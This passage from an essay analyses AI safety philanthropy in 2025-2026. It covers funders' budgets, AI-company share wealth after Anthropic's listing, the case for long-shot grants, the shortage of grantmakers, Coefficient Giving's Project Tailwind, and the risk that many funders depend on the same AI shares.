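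| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate from $130 million granted so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Twice the first half of the year |

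With the smaller funders included, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

Small long shots use very little of the field's money. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving published 226, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund could double its giving with a third of one per cent of the money expected in 2026. The field can clearly still afford to back hundreds of unproven people, but it is harder to say whether the large grants should be long shots too.

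### Money from the AI companies

Much more money may be coming. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger said he expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend 10% a year. The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, but if AI safety received only 5%, it would get $2 billion a year, more than the whole field expected in 2026.

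Anthropic is the only one of the companies to have listed so far, selling its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026. OpenAI has filed confidentially but does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what Anthropic and its staff have promised. The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company matches, by up to three to one for longer-serving staff. At $95 a share, the fund, pledges and matches were together worth about $156 billion. The seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can change their minds.

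These amounts rise and fall with the share price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $122.18 on 3 December. By the same calculation, the $156 billion would have been about $121 billion at the low and $200 billion at the high.

Hardly any of it has reached a charity. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, the co-founders may have to wait until November, and the Public Benefit Fund hasn't announced a timetable. The donors may also prefer other causes. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* mentions a co-founder's planned gift to a savings programme for American children. An AI safety funder can reasonably plan for more money in 2027, but not for a particular amount.

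### Odds, size, time and harm

The odds that AI safety work will matter have improved since 2016, and Berger told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well". The research grant in the earlier example had a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, assuming a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in time. Raising that 10% to 50% makes the grant's chance 1 in 20,000. But this improvement multiplies the value of every grant in the field by the same factor, so it supports giving more to AI safety without favoring long shots over established groups.

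To choose between those two, a funder has to compare their odds. In 2016, a funder that wanted AI models tested for dangerous abilities had to bet on people who had never done such testing, but today it can pay METR. Newcomers' odds have probably improved as well, since they can learn from experienced researchers and try their ideas on powerful models. Some also have strong records in other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, is founding an institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians for AI safety research by January 2027.

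A possible hit is smaller where other groups already do similar work, but a newcomer could still be first to work on a neglected problem. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new organisations, says there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." The funder's staff think dozens of new projects should exist, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, or technology for checking that parties to an agreement about AI are keeping it.

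A long shot also has to beat the returns from funding established groups. Suppose each doubling of the field's money adds the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so growth from $550 million to $1.8 billion would cut it by about 70%. A long shot that was a third as good as the last safe grant in 2025 would now be about as good as the last safe grant today. This assumes that the number of useful things to do stayed the same, but it probably grew, because each new generation of AI models gives the established groups more to test.

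A larger budget also makes discoveries more valuable. Suppose a $100,000 trial has a 5% chance of revealing a project that can use $20 million at twice the usual value per dollar. The expected gain is 0.05 × $20 million, equivalent to $1 million of ordinary grants and ten times the trial's cost. If the field could spare only $1 million for the project afterwards, the expected gain would be $50,000 and the trial wouldn't be worth running. This seems to be the best argument for long shots in a rich field, but it applies to cheap trials, not to a $20 million grant for an untested idea.

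Time has become a bigger problem for slow projects. Suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives is the same every year, and that research helps only if it is finished before then. If there is an even chance that the technology arrives within m years, a project that takes T years will finish in time with probability

0.5^(T/m)

| Even odds of arrival within | Two-year project finishes in time | Ten-year project finishes in time |
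|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 93% | 71% |
| 4 years | 71% | 18% |

To be worth as much as the quick project, the slow one has to be 1.3 times as good if there are 20 years, and four times as good if there are only four. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. Automation that soon would be bad for most ten-year research programmes.

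But a quick project can still be very likely to fail. Forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner pushed Coefficient Giving towards starting new organisations, because it saw important gaps and had received no good applications to fill them. A funder should also keep some slow projects, since those would do best if the forecasts are wrong and powerful AI takes decades.

The chance of harm has probably risen most for political work. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that safety money will provoke opposition if it flows "too narrowly and visibly". He gives the example of a draft bill by members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law but overridden many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral judge,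 and he concedes that it was very unlikely to pass. He worries that other politicians will now avoid proposing anything new on AI safety.

The sums are large enough to attract attention. According to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Hostile articles like the one in The Stanford Review will probably become more common, and a clumsy campaign by one grantee can now embarrass hundreds of others.

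Leicht wants donors to respond by funding a wider range of political groups, including some that would disagree with the current ones. That is an argument for more bets, but more groups would make the unilateralist's curse worse. Funders could back many groups that develop and discuss policies, but require broader agreement before paying for a national advertising campaign.

### The shortage of grantmakers

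Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they gave away $1.8 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million.

Coefficient Giving was recruiting in May 2026, and said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. It was willing to hire new graduates for some of the jobs, but could take only a limited number until it had more experienced managers.

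Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS. The fund takes on less experienced people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

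Coefficient Giving declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money. The group might be looking for other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra spending might do some good, but not enough to meet the funder's standard for a grant. The funder might have given it a grant recently and be unable to reassess every grantee every few months, or the group might be waiting for staff to investigate it. The funder added that its new staff would spend much of their time deciding what the field lacks and finding people to start the missing projects, which takes far longer than choosing between applications.

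Of these reasons, the queue and the infrequent reassessments best support the claim of a shortage, because they come from a lack of staff. Alexander's method might well shorten the queue. The high bar is weaker support, because more staff wouldn't make a below-bar grant any better. A funder with a high bar is betting that it will find something better later. If there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives within four years, money held for a year loses about 16% of its value, so the funder has to find a use at least 19% better to make up for the delay. That may be realistic for a funder that is still inventing new projects, but it gets less realistic the longer the funder holds the money.

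The field may also lack good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research at Open Philanthropy, had earlier agreed that a shortage of staff was limiting its giving. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to be funded. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* likewise predicts that the new AI fortunes will supply money faster than anyone can absorb it. More grantmakers won't help much unless they also find founders for new projects.

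The shortage makes small long shots especially hard for a large funder to justify. A grantmaker who directs $30 million over 48 working weeks directs $625,000 a week. If spending a week on a $20,000 grant delays that $625,000 by a year, and the delay makes it 16% less valuable, the field loses as much good as $100,000 of ordinary grants would do. The $20,000 grant has to be more than five times as good per dollar to make up for the delay. A regrantor who already knows the applicant avoids most of this loss. So Manifund could be right that a newcomer's first $100,000 does more good than a large funder's last $100,000, even if the large funder has better judgment.

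### Founding organisations to order

Through Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, Coefficient Giving offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more available to teams that have strong records. Its staff also identify gaps, outline organisations that could fill them, and recruit founders to lead them.

This is closer to the DARPA model than to Karnofsky's 2016 preference for backing other people's plans. The historical cases of funders who led the creation of successful organisations give it some support. Coefficient Giving says it has had strong success with the method so far, but hasn't published results that would let anyone check.

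The two stages can save a lot of money. If ten teams each received $2 million and the best two then received $20 million each, the funder would spend $60 million, compared with $200 million for building all ten from the start. The trial could test a founder, but not whether the problem was worth solving. The same staff make that judgment each time, so if they are wrong about what the field needs, many of the new organisations will fail together. Coefficient Giving also had to close a request for proposals to free staff for this work, so some outsiders with their own ideas lost a way to reach the funder.

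Very large grants concentrate the risk further. With $1 billion, a funder could make about 565 grants of the average size that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but only six the size of its $160 million grant to Resolution. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 53% chance that they all failed. Grants this large therefore make sense only with much better odds than Karnofsky was willing to accept. Redwood's $36 million grant, which Smith dates to November 2025, meets that condition because Redwood had already been working for four years. Such grants may be excellent investments in proven teams, but they aren't long shots.

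Hits-based giving in its original sense survives mostly among smaller funders. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, for instance, still names it as a policy in *Our grantmaking process*. Its example is an obscure policy proposal that governments may completely ignore but might adopt.

Governments and companies have begun to pay for speculative research too. In February 2026 Business Today reported that OpenAI would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. This brought the fund to more than £27 million. It makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million in subjects ranging from cryptography to economics. OpenAI said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, and that its money would not influence which projects the fund chose.

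If governments take over funding this kind of academic research, philanthropists lose some of their advantage there but keep it in work that a government or company is unlikely to pay for, such as criticism of government policy or investigations that could embarrass an AI company. Berger also told Smith that government AI institutes had struggled to keep their staff, which leaves room for charities even where governments are willing to pay.

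### One risk for every funder

The funders' money increasingly depends on the same few companies, even if the funders look independent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, like those of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything.

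Charities that don't work on AI have some of the same exposure. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some future money for mosquito nets will come from those investments.

A grantee usually protects itself by finding several funders. If each of three funders has an independent 10% chance of stopping its support, the chance that all three stop is 1 in 1,000. If a single fall in AI shares, itself with a 10% chance, would make all three stop, the chance is 1 in 10. Raising money from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders may not help much, because the two companies' shares could fall together. On 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below target, and Anthropic's shares fell about 3% overnight, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The fall was small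 and followed a week of large gains, so some investors may have been taking profits.

One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less after one. This is right if shares fall because AI has stopped improving, since everyone would then have more time to prepare, but not if they fall for other reasons. Chen mentions that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of another company's AI, and Mint lists competition from freely available models among the risks to its shares. In either case, AI would be as dangerous as before, and safety work would have lost much of its funding.

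The newest organisations would probably suffer most. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky raised the standard for grants, and funders who had just lost most of their wealth would have even more reason to do so. A group that Coefficient Giving founded in 2026 could have dozens of staff by 2028 but few results yet. Donors can protect such groups by selling the shares when they promise a grant, rather than when each payment is due, but most Anthropic employees won't be able to do that until spring 2027.
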